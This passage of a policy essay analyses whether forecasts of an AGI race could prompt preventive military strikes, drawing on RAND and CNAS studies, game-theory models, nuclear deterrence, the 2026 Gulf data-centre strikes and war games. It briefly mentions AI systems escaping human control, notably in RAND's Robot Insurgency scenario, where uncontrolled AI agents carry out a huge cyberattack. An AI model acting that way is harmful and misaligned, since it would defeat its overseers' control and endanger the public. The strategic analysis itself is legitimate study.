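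They disagree mainly about whether the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion could run for long on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks progress would probably accelerate a lot. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to assign that a high probability, since the loop might die out early. More satellite images would not settle this, because both can already see the same chips.

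Patel notes that Kokotajlo and Erdil do not consider the difference between their probabilities huge, but it could matter a great deal to a government near its threshold for war. In the first section's example, leaders attacked when they put the chance of a rival's dominance above 30%. If they thought an intelligence explosion in the rival's laboratories would bring dominance, they would attack if they accepted Kokotajlo's estimate but not if they accepted Erdil's.

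The record of AI timeline forecasts gives little reason to trust anyone's date. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047, thirteen years earlier. In April 2025, Erdil expected AGI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible (Metacast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, 2025). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. Kokotajlo has moved his date in both directions, and in late 2025 he said "around 2030" after progress ran slower than in *AI 2027*.

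People with exceptional records of predicting world events have also done badly at forecasting AI. In a 2022 tournament, these "superforecasters" gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Most of these errors underestimated AI, just as American analysts usually underestimated foreign nuclear programmes. But a government that moved every forecast date earlier to compensate could attack years too soon.

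### Who will get there first?

A forecaster can be badly wrong about when each country will reach AGI and still be right about which one gets there first. Suppose an agency expects the United States to reach AGI in January 2030 and China in July 2030. The error in each forecast is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 months. If the two errors are independent, the gap between the dates has a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 months. The expected six-month lead is 0.35 of that, so the United States would be first about 64% of the time. If each forecast had a standard deviation of 3 months instead, the standard deviation of the gap would be 4.2 months, and the United States would be first about 92% of the time.

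| Standard deviation of the error in each date | Apparent leader is first | Apparent leader is first by more than a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 57% | 43% |
| 12 months | 64% | 36% |
| 6 months | 76% | 24% |
| 3 months | 92% | 8% |

When its forecast errors are smaller, the agency is surer which country will finish first and considers a long American lead less likely. If China feared only a lead of more than a year, it would conclude from a better forecast that it would probably lose the race and that losing would probably be tolerable. The effect reverses if the expected gap is more than a year. With forecast dates eighteen months apart, the chance of a lead of more than a year rises from 64% to 92% as the errors shrink from 12 months to 3.

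The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but the two forecasts will share some of them. If AGI takes two years longer to build than expected, both dates slip by two years and the order stays the same, because shared errors cancel when the agency subtracts one date from the other. Suppose each date still has a total error of 12 months, made up of a shared error of 11.6 months and an error of 3 months specific to each country. (Independent errors add as squares, and 11.6² + 3² is about 12².) The apparent leader then reaches AGI first 92% of the time, even though the agency could easily be a year out on both dates.

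Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about something that would affect both countries' progress, since the feedback loop would probably work in either country if it works at all. Errors about it largely cancel in a comparison of the two, but errors about export rules, theft or a company's decision to slow down do not, because these affect each country differently. A government may therefore know fairly well who is ahead but have little idea when its last chance to attack will come. Better intelligence on the rival's chips would improve its judgment of who is ahead far more than its estimate of when that chance will come.

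### Can AI systems make better forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that asks AI systems and people for the probabilities of future events. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others ask how published figures such as share prices will change. The test uses a version of the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

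In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI system, after adjusting for question difficulty. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. AI systems could soon be useful for the public parts of a forecast, such as next year's chip exports or the date of a company's next release.

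AI forecasting systems are much less useful for predicting a rival's secret lead. ForecastBench averages their scores over many questions with public answers, but whether a hidden programme was six months from superintelligence may never become public. Forecasting share prices well does not show that a system can detect a hidden laboratory or deliberate deception. Asking ten AI systems would also help less than it seems, because systems trained on much the same text are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

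### Would the lead be decisive?

The forecast of what a lead would be worth has the least evidence. CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and describes five ways it could change the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. These may not all favour the country that gets AGI first, which could end up worse off than its rival if it lost control of its own AI.

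Analysts also disagree about which kind of lead matters. Most public estimates compare the best models and suggest that China is close. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is computing power, because the country with nine times as many chips can run about nine times as many AI workers, even if both countries have equally good models. On that view, China could match every American model and still have reason for fear, so it might take little comfort from trailing by fewer months.

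Measuring a lead in months can also mislead because the pace of AI research may change. In the kind of explosion Erdil describes and considers unlikely, AI research makes ten years of progress in six months. A country six months behind at the end of it would need ten years to catch up at the ordinary pace. Sullivan's six-month lead could therefore be a modest commercial advantage or an enormous military one, depending on whether such an explosion happens.

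The United States and China may not be racing towards the same thing. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide China's AI researchers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. An American forecast that treats every Chinese data centre as part of a bid for superintelligence could overstate the threat even if its chip count were exact.

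In 1963 Robert Johnson could base his forecast of a nuclear-armed China on eighteen years of experience with nuclear weapons. No state has yet held a decisive lead in AI, so a government making the same kind of forecast today has no comparable experience to test it against.

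## How strong is the case for attack when the prize is advanced AI?

In the nuclear cases, governments attacked when they were badly frightened and force looked workable. Analysts who apply the same reasoning to AI disagree about how much a government should fear a rival's lead and how much an attack could achieve. Burdette and Demelash have made the most systematic attempt, in a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. One of the founders of the AI company Anthropic quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025):

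- what kind of power shift leaders expect
- how effective each way of preventing it would be
- how much each would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

A forecast of a rival's lead mostly informs the first of these. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. So an accurate forecast adds much pressure to attack only if several of these conditions actually hold.

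Even then, leaders would have to believe that force could stop the shift without starting a general war that left them just as badly off. If each of the four variables had an even chance of favouring an attack, and they were independent, all four would favour it one time in sixteen. They probably aren't independent, because leaders who think a rival wants to destroy them tend to believe the worst about its technology too.

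### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive military action. They found that war was unlikely in all three, but a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

Their variables suggest some reasons. Before anyone has AGI, a trailing state must act on a guess about a technology nobody has seen, against a rival that may be as strong as it is. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may also expect it to make an attack more effective and retaliation easier to withstand. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, so a monopoly alone is hardly enough to lead to an attack.

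If this finding is right, the leader's forecast of how soon its rival will catch up may be the dangerous one. American companies have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months, so an American monopoly on AGI might be short. An accurate forecast that it would end within months could tempt the United States to attack, while a forecast that it would last for years would remove the urgency. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the dangers of a race, including preventive war, can continue long after someone builds AGI.

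The abstract of the paper's first version, which appeared on 2 May 2025, is about "preventive war" and compares the chance of war in different situations. The abstract of the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, is about "preventive military action". It still describes war as unlikely, but now compares the chance of preventive attacks. The new wording is better because a state could sabotage a rival's programme without starting a war. For the same reason, a low probability of war is weak evidence about the probability of sabotage.

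### Uncertainty can push leaders either way

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (*Geopolitical Risks in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*) classifies how a state might respond to a rival that seems about to win the race. It also considers a state that already has AGI and faces a challenge to its new dominance. Drawing on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, it concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong. But uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is.

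Both effects are possible because leaders treat doubt differently. Suppose a rival's lead would certainly do a state 20 units of harm, and attacking would do it 30. The state has no reason to attack. Now suppose the lead has a 10% chance of doing 200 units of harm, enough to destroy the state, and otherwise does none. The average harm is still 20, so leaders who go by averages still wouldn't attack. Leaders who refuse to accept more than a 5% chance of destruction might attack. Leaders who want proof before they risk a war wouldn't attack in either case.

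In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. States could easily misjudge each other then, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that speed itself is dangerous because rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety, and a state that believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first.

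Kreps's argument supports better forecasts but not necessarily a faster race. A race could shorten the period of doubt but also give each side less time to check an alarming report. Competitors also have reasons to hide their progress, so a race may well be less transparent than slower development.

### Would a race invite an attack?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is also a case for attacking whoever is ahead. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. If so, China should regard an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before completion. The United States would have the same reason to attack a Chinese project.

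Katzke and Futerman do not claim these assumptions are true. They say a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in military capability and a way to undermine nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or interfere in time. Their argument is therefore aimed at people who already believe superintelligence would be decisive, and it has little force for anyone who doubts this.

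Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might think they could still win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required, and ignorance contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. That leaves a close race in which each side thinks it could still win.

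More precise forecasts could take that hope away. In the earlier example, where the United States is expected to lead by six months, smaller forecast errors cut China's chance of finishing first from 36% to 8%. If even a short lead would be decisive, China would then have one less reason for restraint.

Rendall and colleagues think an attack is especially likely if a rival's intelligence explosion is evident, but they also see a less direct route to war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already dispute its status. An AI race could help turn a crisis there into a war even if neither government decided to attack an AI programme.

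### A game of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both economies grow most if both countries cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both choose sabotage.

The middle column below shows made-up payoffs with this structure. The right-hand column subtracts 2 unless both sides cooperate, to represent dangers that threaten everyone, such as losing control of AI.

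| What the two sides do | Payoff to your side | Payoff with a shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| You sabotage, the rival cooperates | 4 | 2 |
| You cooperate, the rival sabotages | 0 | −2 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | −1 |

Without the shared danger, sabotage scores one point more than cooperation whatever the rival does, so a forecast of the rival's choice doesn't change which option is better. With the danger, each side does best by matching the other, so it should cooperate if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Root finds that risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation this way. Katzke and Futerman likewise call the race a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to.

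Root also adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and preemptive strikes (preventive ones, in Gray's terms). Each addition makes the contest more competitive and less stable. This is a little surprising for repeated play, which often helps rivals cooperate by letting each punish the other later. In the middle column, the threat of ending all future cooperation can keep both sides cooperating if each values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. If a wonder weapon raised the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 to 10, that minimum would rise to 78%. A weapon or strike that ended the contest would leave no later round for punishment.

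A game like this shows which assumptions lead to sabotage, but its result depends entirely on the payoffs. Whether the middle or right-hand column describes a real government's situation depends on what its leaders think AGI would do.

### Can AGI overcome nuclear weapons?

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why decline can lead to war, doubts that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter for Perry World House, he argues that it would allow neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear state nor a perfect defence against its missiles. Nobody could test either one under real conditions, and the nuclear state could respond with decoys, random movements, other means of delivery, or command systems isolated from outside networks. Even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a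 nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or spread subversion on a large scale. An attack on one country's AI programme would do little to prevent this if others could build the same systems.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat may be hard to imagine but still not improbable. When we speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, we might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The objection is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't help a government estimate the risk. It applies equally to a superintelligence that finds a perfect defence and to one that finds a perfect way around that defence.

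Fearon's case seems stronger for AGI over the next few years than for a superintelligence with decades to work. Finding hidden submarines and building missile defences take sensors, factories and testing as well as intelligence, and a rival would have time to notice. But this is only partly reassuring, because in Fearon's theory of war a declining state may attack even if it does not fear invasion. Nuclear weapons might protect China from conquest by an American superintelligence but not protect its trade, its claim to Taiwan or its government's hold on power.

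Leaders could also attack because of a danger that does not exist. In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whatever the technology can actually do. LawAI expects countries that fear for their nuclear deterrent to take high-risk measures to preserve it. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would not help much unless leaders also understood nuclear forces better and trusted that understanding.

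### How much time would an attack buy?

An attack on data centres would leave intact the victim's researchers, published methods and any copies of trained models stored elsewhere. The victim's government could also take computing power from commercial users. If its most advanced project used a tenth of the country's AI chips and an attack destroyed 70% of the country's total, the surviving 30% would still be three times what the project had been using. The attack would set the project back much more if the project needed most of the country's chips, or if rivals could stop it from buying replacements.

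Delay is also less useful to an attacker in a race than in the nuclear cases. Israel could be content with any delay to an Iraqi bomb because it did not want Iraq's reactor for itself. The United States and China, however, are both developing advanced AI. If China trailed by seven months and set the American programme back by a year, China would lead by five months, and the United States would have the motive to attack that China had before. The attacker could avoid this by stopping its own programme as well, but the victim would have little reason to believe that it had stopped.

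To judge an attack, leaders would need to forecast more than the current lead. They would also need to forecast how quickly the rival would recover, whether it would respond by concentrating its resources on AI, and what other countries' companies would do in the meantime. Even after Iran's nuclear sites were bombed, estimates of the delay to its programme ranged from a few months to two years.

A country can make an attack less attractive by making its AI industry harder to disable. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. It calls for the United States to build defences against AI-enabled military capabilities and keep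 its options open however AI develops.

Making American data centres more resilient could raise the risk of an attack before the work is finished. Menachem Begin attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor partly because he knew when it would become too dangerous to bomb. A rival that could forecast when American data centres would be much better protected would have a similar deadline. It would have less reason to hurry if resilience were built gradually, or before anyone was close to AGI.

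### The risk of nuclear war

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker as much as the rival's superintelligence would. But leaders might hope to contain the conflict by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Because these seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation, having them as options could make an attack more likely.

Suppose leaders care only about avoiding ruin, which could come from a nuclear war or from a rival's dominance. If they do nothing, the chance of ruin is d. An attack leads to nuclear war with probability w. If it doesn't, it removes the danger from the rival with probability s. The chance of ruin if they attack is w + (1 − w)(1 − s)d, so they would accept any risk of nuclear war w below sd / (1 − (1 − s)d).

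| Chance of ruin without an attack | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war if an attack works 30% of the time | If it works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8% |
| 30% | 11% | 26% |
| 60% | 31% | 55% |
| 90% | 73% | 88% |

At the top of the table, nuclear weapons deter an attack quite easily. In the first section's example, three separate doubts reduced the danger to one in eight. Leaders who accepted that figure and expected a 30% chance of success would attack only if they put the risk of nuclear war below about 4%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident that bombing another nuclear power wouldn't start a nuclear war.

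Nuclear deterrence gets much weaker further down the table. A forecast that raised the danger from 10% to 60% would also raise the acceptable risk of nuclear war from 3% to 31%. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a precedent, because the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby. The table assumes that a rival's dominance would be as bad as nuclear war, which many people would reject. If leaders thought nuclear war was twice as bad, the 31% would fall to 11%.

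Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI programmes: making the attacks unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and offering rewards for restraint. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. The last row of the table also suggests that threats have little effect on leaders who think they face ruin anyway. Such leaders might respond better to reassurance, although the commitment problem makes that hard to provide.

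### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in March 2026, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). This is believed to be the first direct military attack on a big American cloud company. On 5 March, American and Israeli forces responded by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran.

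According to the digital rights organisation SMEX, Amazon confirmed that the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that fighting the fires caused water damage. A taxi and delivery platform, two payment companies and the software company Snowflake had disruptions. Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time and advised customers to move their work out of the region. Much of the computing could continue elsewhere, but a large training run would be harder to move if no other site had enough free chips.

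According to Georgia Tech, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Just Security found no public reports on whether the United States had used data centres in the Gulf to store data or run AI for the war. American rules generally require cloud companies to keep government data inside the United States or on military premises.

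In The Intercept (2026), the international lawyer Ioannis Kalpouzos explains that a data centre used "solely or primarily for military applications" is a lawful target. A preventive attack on an AI programme would be much harder to justify on these grounds, because the data centre might be serving millions of ordinary customers and the feared military use would not have begun. Iran, by contrast, attacked data centres during a war, over what it said they were already being used for.

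### What did CNAS recommend?

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* divides the coming competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes recommends the exercise on stopping China, better tracking of AI progress, talks with China about AI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

Neither the summary nor the recommendations mention bombing, although an exercise on intervention could include it. Press coverage focused on strikes. Wilkins's headline was that a former Obama official thought it was time to consider them. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, Stokes used an online event in early September to discuss measures ranging from diplomacy to physical strikes on Chinese data centres. He acknowledged that strikes could lead to all-out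 war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at a Washington watchdog, called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over what they might be used for.

Stokes also said at the event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. This could restrain a government, because officials who have set a high standard of evidence in advance may find it harder to attack on a rumour. It could also make a forecast more likely to prompt an attack, because officials who have agreed what evidence would justify attacking may feel pressure to act when an agency reports that evidence, even if the agency is wrong.

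Hu Xijin replied that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war, and retaliate against the American mainland as well as American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific. He insisted that he did not want a war, and that only the prospect of very heavy losses would deter one. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but Chinese planners who read about the proposed exercise could reasonably conclude that they need a plan too.

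### Should anyone tell the leaders?

Clark sees a dilemma in Burdette and Demelash's results. People who work on AI policy can try to make leaders understand how powerful AI may become, or they can say little and hope the technology proves stabilising when it arrives. Most people would choose to inform leaders, but leaders are more likely to attack if they believe AGI will be transformative, so informing them could make war more likely.

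The dilemma is real, but Clark's version treats belief in powerful AI as a single belief, while the four variables separate it into several. Telling leaders that AGI could transform military power may alarm them, but telling them that an attack might delay a rival by only months, that the rival could recover, or that a nuclear deterrent would probably survive gives them reasons not to attack. A briefing that covered AGI's military potential but left out these limits would be more dangerous than one that covered both.

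Keeping quiet also has risks. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence may also underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Leaders may also come to take the subject seriously anyway. If they first did so during a rival's intelligence explosion, they would have only weeks or months to learn about it, judge the evidence and choose a response. Thinking about it years earlier would at least have given them time to negotiate.

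It may also be too late to keep quiet about the prize. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Other governments can learn from it that the American president believes in the prize, but not how large he thinks it is, how long it would last, or what he would do to stop someone else from winning it.

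## What do people do in war games when a rival seems about to win?

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival that was about to win an AI race, but hundreds of people have faced that choice in war games. Players act as leaders, make decisions under time pressure and deal with the results. In one long-running game, the side that was falling behind often turned to force.

### Intelligence Rising

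Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies from both countries. They race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

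Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses two actions, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or moving troops, and divides its AI researchers among projects. The teams choose at the same time and can keep some of their actions and research secret. A facilitator then uses dice and judgement to decide what happens.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, gives two ways to win. A team can safely develop AGI or an equivalent set of AI services, or it can hold a three-point lead over every other team in military power, cyber power, soft power or budget for a full turn. Everyone loses if a team builds such AI without enough safety work, or if the global stability score falls to zero.

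In "quite a few games", the team or alliance in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In a typical case, China and Tencent learned from published research or spying that Alphabet was pursuing transformative AI, and launched a cyber operation to halt the work or steal it. Other attacks used conventional forces, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Players attacked because they feared the winner's power, but sometimes a government also attacked because it thought the leading companies were neglecting safety. A better forecast of the companies' lead would not have removed that concern about safety.

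In about a third of the more recent games, China also invaded Taiwan, mainly to take control of its chip factories. These invasions set American companies back badly. Attacks on the chip supply generally slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and they made the world less stable.

Races often ended in last-minute negotiations, which usually failed because there was too little time. When teams did reach a deal, one of them often broke it, and the game could end in a cyberattack or a war. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply. Usually at least one team cheated, typically one with many AI researchers.

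Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that lets both democratic and non-democratic governments survive, whoever wins. But they could not say what would stop the winner from breaking the agreement, which looks very much like a commitment problem.

They observed that building up military power seemed less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because teams had to build their military in public but could build their cyber power in secret. If that is the reason, a clearer view of a rival's strength had a calming effect, which is directly relevant to forecasts. But the reason may instead be that players were more willing to use cyber power, since they seemed to think that using it broke fewer norms.

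### How the rules encourage an attack

Fearon doubts that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. But under the rules of Intelligence Rising, a team that safely builds AGI wins, so a trailing team doesn't have to wonder whether the leader's success would be so bad.

The rules also make coming second almost as bad as a global disaster, so a team that expects to lose gives up little by starting a war that drives global stability to zero. A real government, by contrast, would usually rather come second than see its cities destroyed.

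Players also know roughly when the game will end and that they won't face consequences afterward, which makes late attacks and broken promises less surprising.

Even under these rules, second place was often less hopeless than it seemed. More than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn, so there was no single winner. Some of the teams that attacked to prevent a rival's monopoly might have got there at about the same time if they had waited. (The result could still be a disaster, since each team's AI had to pass its own safety check, and a single failure spoiled the ending for everyone.)

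Players probably knew more about their rivals' progress than a real government would. The game divides AI progress into four numbered levels, with AGI at the top, so a spy could learn exactly which level a rival had reached, whereas real analysts have no such scale. Players could still miss secret research.

### The players and the facilitators

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry a lot about AI. The other 38 groups included students, university and training courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. No group was listed as a government or an army, though three were listed only as "other". At least 39 games included someone who worked on AI or was training to.

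Most players came from Europe or the United States, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The attacks by "China" are therefore mostly evidence of what Westerners interested in AI think China would do. Players also tended to portray China as careful about AI safety and more consistent than the United States, but Chinese officials might play the role differently.

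Three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged its outcomes and helped write the study. They say running it made them much more worried about a war over AI. They watched many people struggle with the problem, so their worry deserves some weight. But it isn't independent evidence, because they had written the rules under which the attacks made sense.

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw for a smaller exercise, which tested their campaigning strategies against rapid AI progress. Both games ended with the United States and China escalating towards war, according to *AGI × Animals Wargame*. In one account, the United States tightened export controls, a short pause in AI development collapsed, and China began to stockpile food. So the pattern isn't unique to Intelligence Rising, although the same expectations about a US-China race may have shaped both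 exercises.

### Two Moonshots

RAND's exercises are shorter, and the players decide whether a lead would be decisive. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis involving advanced AI. They often play the president's most senior security advisers, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. The players discuss options that their staffs have supposedly prepared and recommend what the president should do.

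The *Infinite Potential* report by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks the government for help after crossing a threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

Both pieces of news are less certain than they sound. The 12 months are a target in a Chinese plan, and governments often miss targets. The American company has a reason to make its achievement sound important. Participants noticed this problem and discussed how the government could check such technical claims itself.

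The participants' advice depended heavily on how much time they thought remained and whether they thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Their estimates of the time remaining depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, and seriously considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Carrying out such a response would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

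Many of the "more aggressive" ideas were peaceful, such as investing more money, relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to government data. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

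People given the same briefing disagreed about how urgent the situation was, which is the most useful result for forecasting. A more precise date for China's AGI would not have settled the argument, because participants could still have disagreed about what China would have on that date and how much it would matter. They said the government should be able to judge quickly whether AGI gives the first country to build it a lasting advantage.

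The belief that little time remains may also weaken the checks on a bad forecast. Normal procedures are slow partly because they give other agencies a chance to object. If leaders bypass them because of a forecast that AGI is near, fewer people can question it.

RAND didn't assign beliefs to participants at random, so the results don't establish that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice. Someone who already distrusts China may be more likely to believe both that AGI would be decisive and that the United States should respond forcefully. The scenario also has no Chinese team to respond to the Americans' choices, whereas in Intelligence Rising a team that attacks may face retaliation from another team.

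### Blaming the wrong country

Smith and colleagues' report covers a different scenario, Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times. The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on the United States that nobody can trace. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, an out-of-control AI system or someone else. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

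The scenario shows a danger for any government that relies on covert sabotage, though it isn't about a rival's lead. A victim that already expects its rival to attack may blame it for an accident, a criminal's work or a fault in the victim's own AI. A good forecast of the AI race could make this mistake more likely, because an unexplained failure in the leader's data centres will look suspicious when both sides know that the trailing country has a strong motive for sabotage and little time left.

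### What can games show?

Games are useful for finding options and arguments that an analyst working alone might miss. Smith and colleagues recommend them for problems whose important factors nobody understands yet. Girven, who has written for RAND about its "Day After" AGI games, says their purpose is preparedness rather than prediction. RAND ran 52 sessions across nine scenarios in the first year of the series, and its *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the total in the hundreds.

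Even hundreds of sessions would not show how often real leaders would attack, because players don't face the consequences of an attack. In the nuclear cases, several governments planned attacks and then held back when they had to decide. A game that ends in an attack may have captured the planning without the last-minute doubts. Players also don't feel the fear of a leader who believes that the country's survival is at stake, so a game could instead understate the danger.

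Six runs in which no group recommended an attack would also be weak evidence that attacks are rare, because the sample is so small. If a third of all groups would recommend an attack in a certain scenario, there would still be a 9% chance of seeing no such recommendation in six runs. If a tenth of groups would recommend one, that chance would be 53%.

The person running the game can also bias the outcome. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, recommends using simpler games that test a specific hypothesis, running them several times with different players, and limiting the influence of judges' biases. Varied groups have played Intelligence Rising many times, but it is a broad teaching game that relies heavily on the facilitator's judgement.

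### Would a more precise forecast change the players' choices?

None of these exercises varied only the precision of a forecast. In Intelligence Rising, what players learned about their rivals depended on how well they spied and how much their rivals hid. Two Moonshots started every group with the same Chinese target of 12 months.

Two experiments outside AI come closer. The laboratory study by Abbink, Dong and Huang varied the size of a coming power shift, but not how sure players were that it would come. In a 2013 survey experiment, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks told people in Britain and the United States that a country would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and asked whether they would support attacking its nuclear sites. Everyone read the same date, but support was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy, mainly because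 people found a democracy less threatening and thought it more wrong to attack one. As with Bush and Olmert over the Syrian reactor, people could accept the same facts about the weapon and still disagree about an attack.

A direct test of whether the precision of an AI forecast affects decisions to attack would be fairly simple to design. Some groups could read that China will reach AGI in 12 months, and others that it will take between 3 and 21 months, with every month equally likely. Both forecasts average 12 months, so a difference in how often the groups chose to attack would come from the precision of the forecast. The briefing would also have to specify the size and value of China's lead, or players would make their own assumptions, as they did in Two Moonshots.

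If 20% of groups attacked after the vague forecast and 40% after the precise one, the test would need about 80 groups for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At the rate of RAND's first year, those 160 sessions would take about three years.

AI systems could play thousands of rounds in that time. But War on the Rocks (2026) calls it a category error to treat contests between language models as war games, because war games are meant to study how people think. Those rounds would mostly show how AI systems respond to a more precise forecast, and a president might respond quite differently.

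## How is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction supposed to work, and can it?

Players in Intelligence Rising often attacked when a rival was about to win and little time was left to bargain. MAIM would have states threaten attack before that point, so that none of them makes a final push for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, also covers keeping AI weapons from terrorists and keeping the American AI industry competitive, but MAIM has drawn most of the criticism.

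### The threat and the ladder

A state that tries to build superintelligence might keep control of it. It could then use superhuman AI scientists and engineers to develop weapons that its rivals could not match, and perhaps to find a way around their nuclear deterrents. Or it might lose control, and the AI would endanger everyone. Either outcome endangers its rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project without knowing which will happen. In most theories of preventive war, a declining state fears only its rival's success, but under MAIM it also fears that its rival will lose control of the AI.

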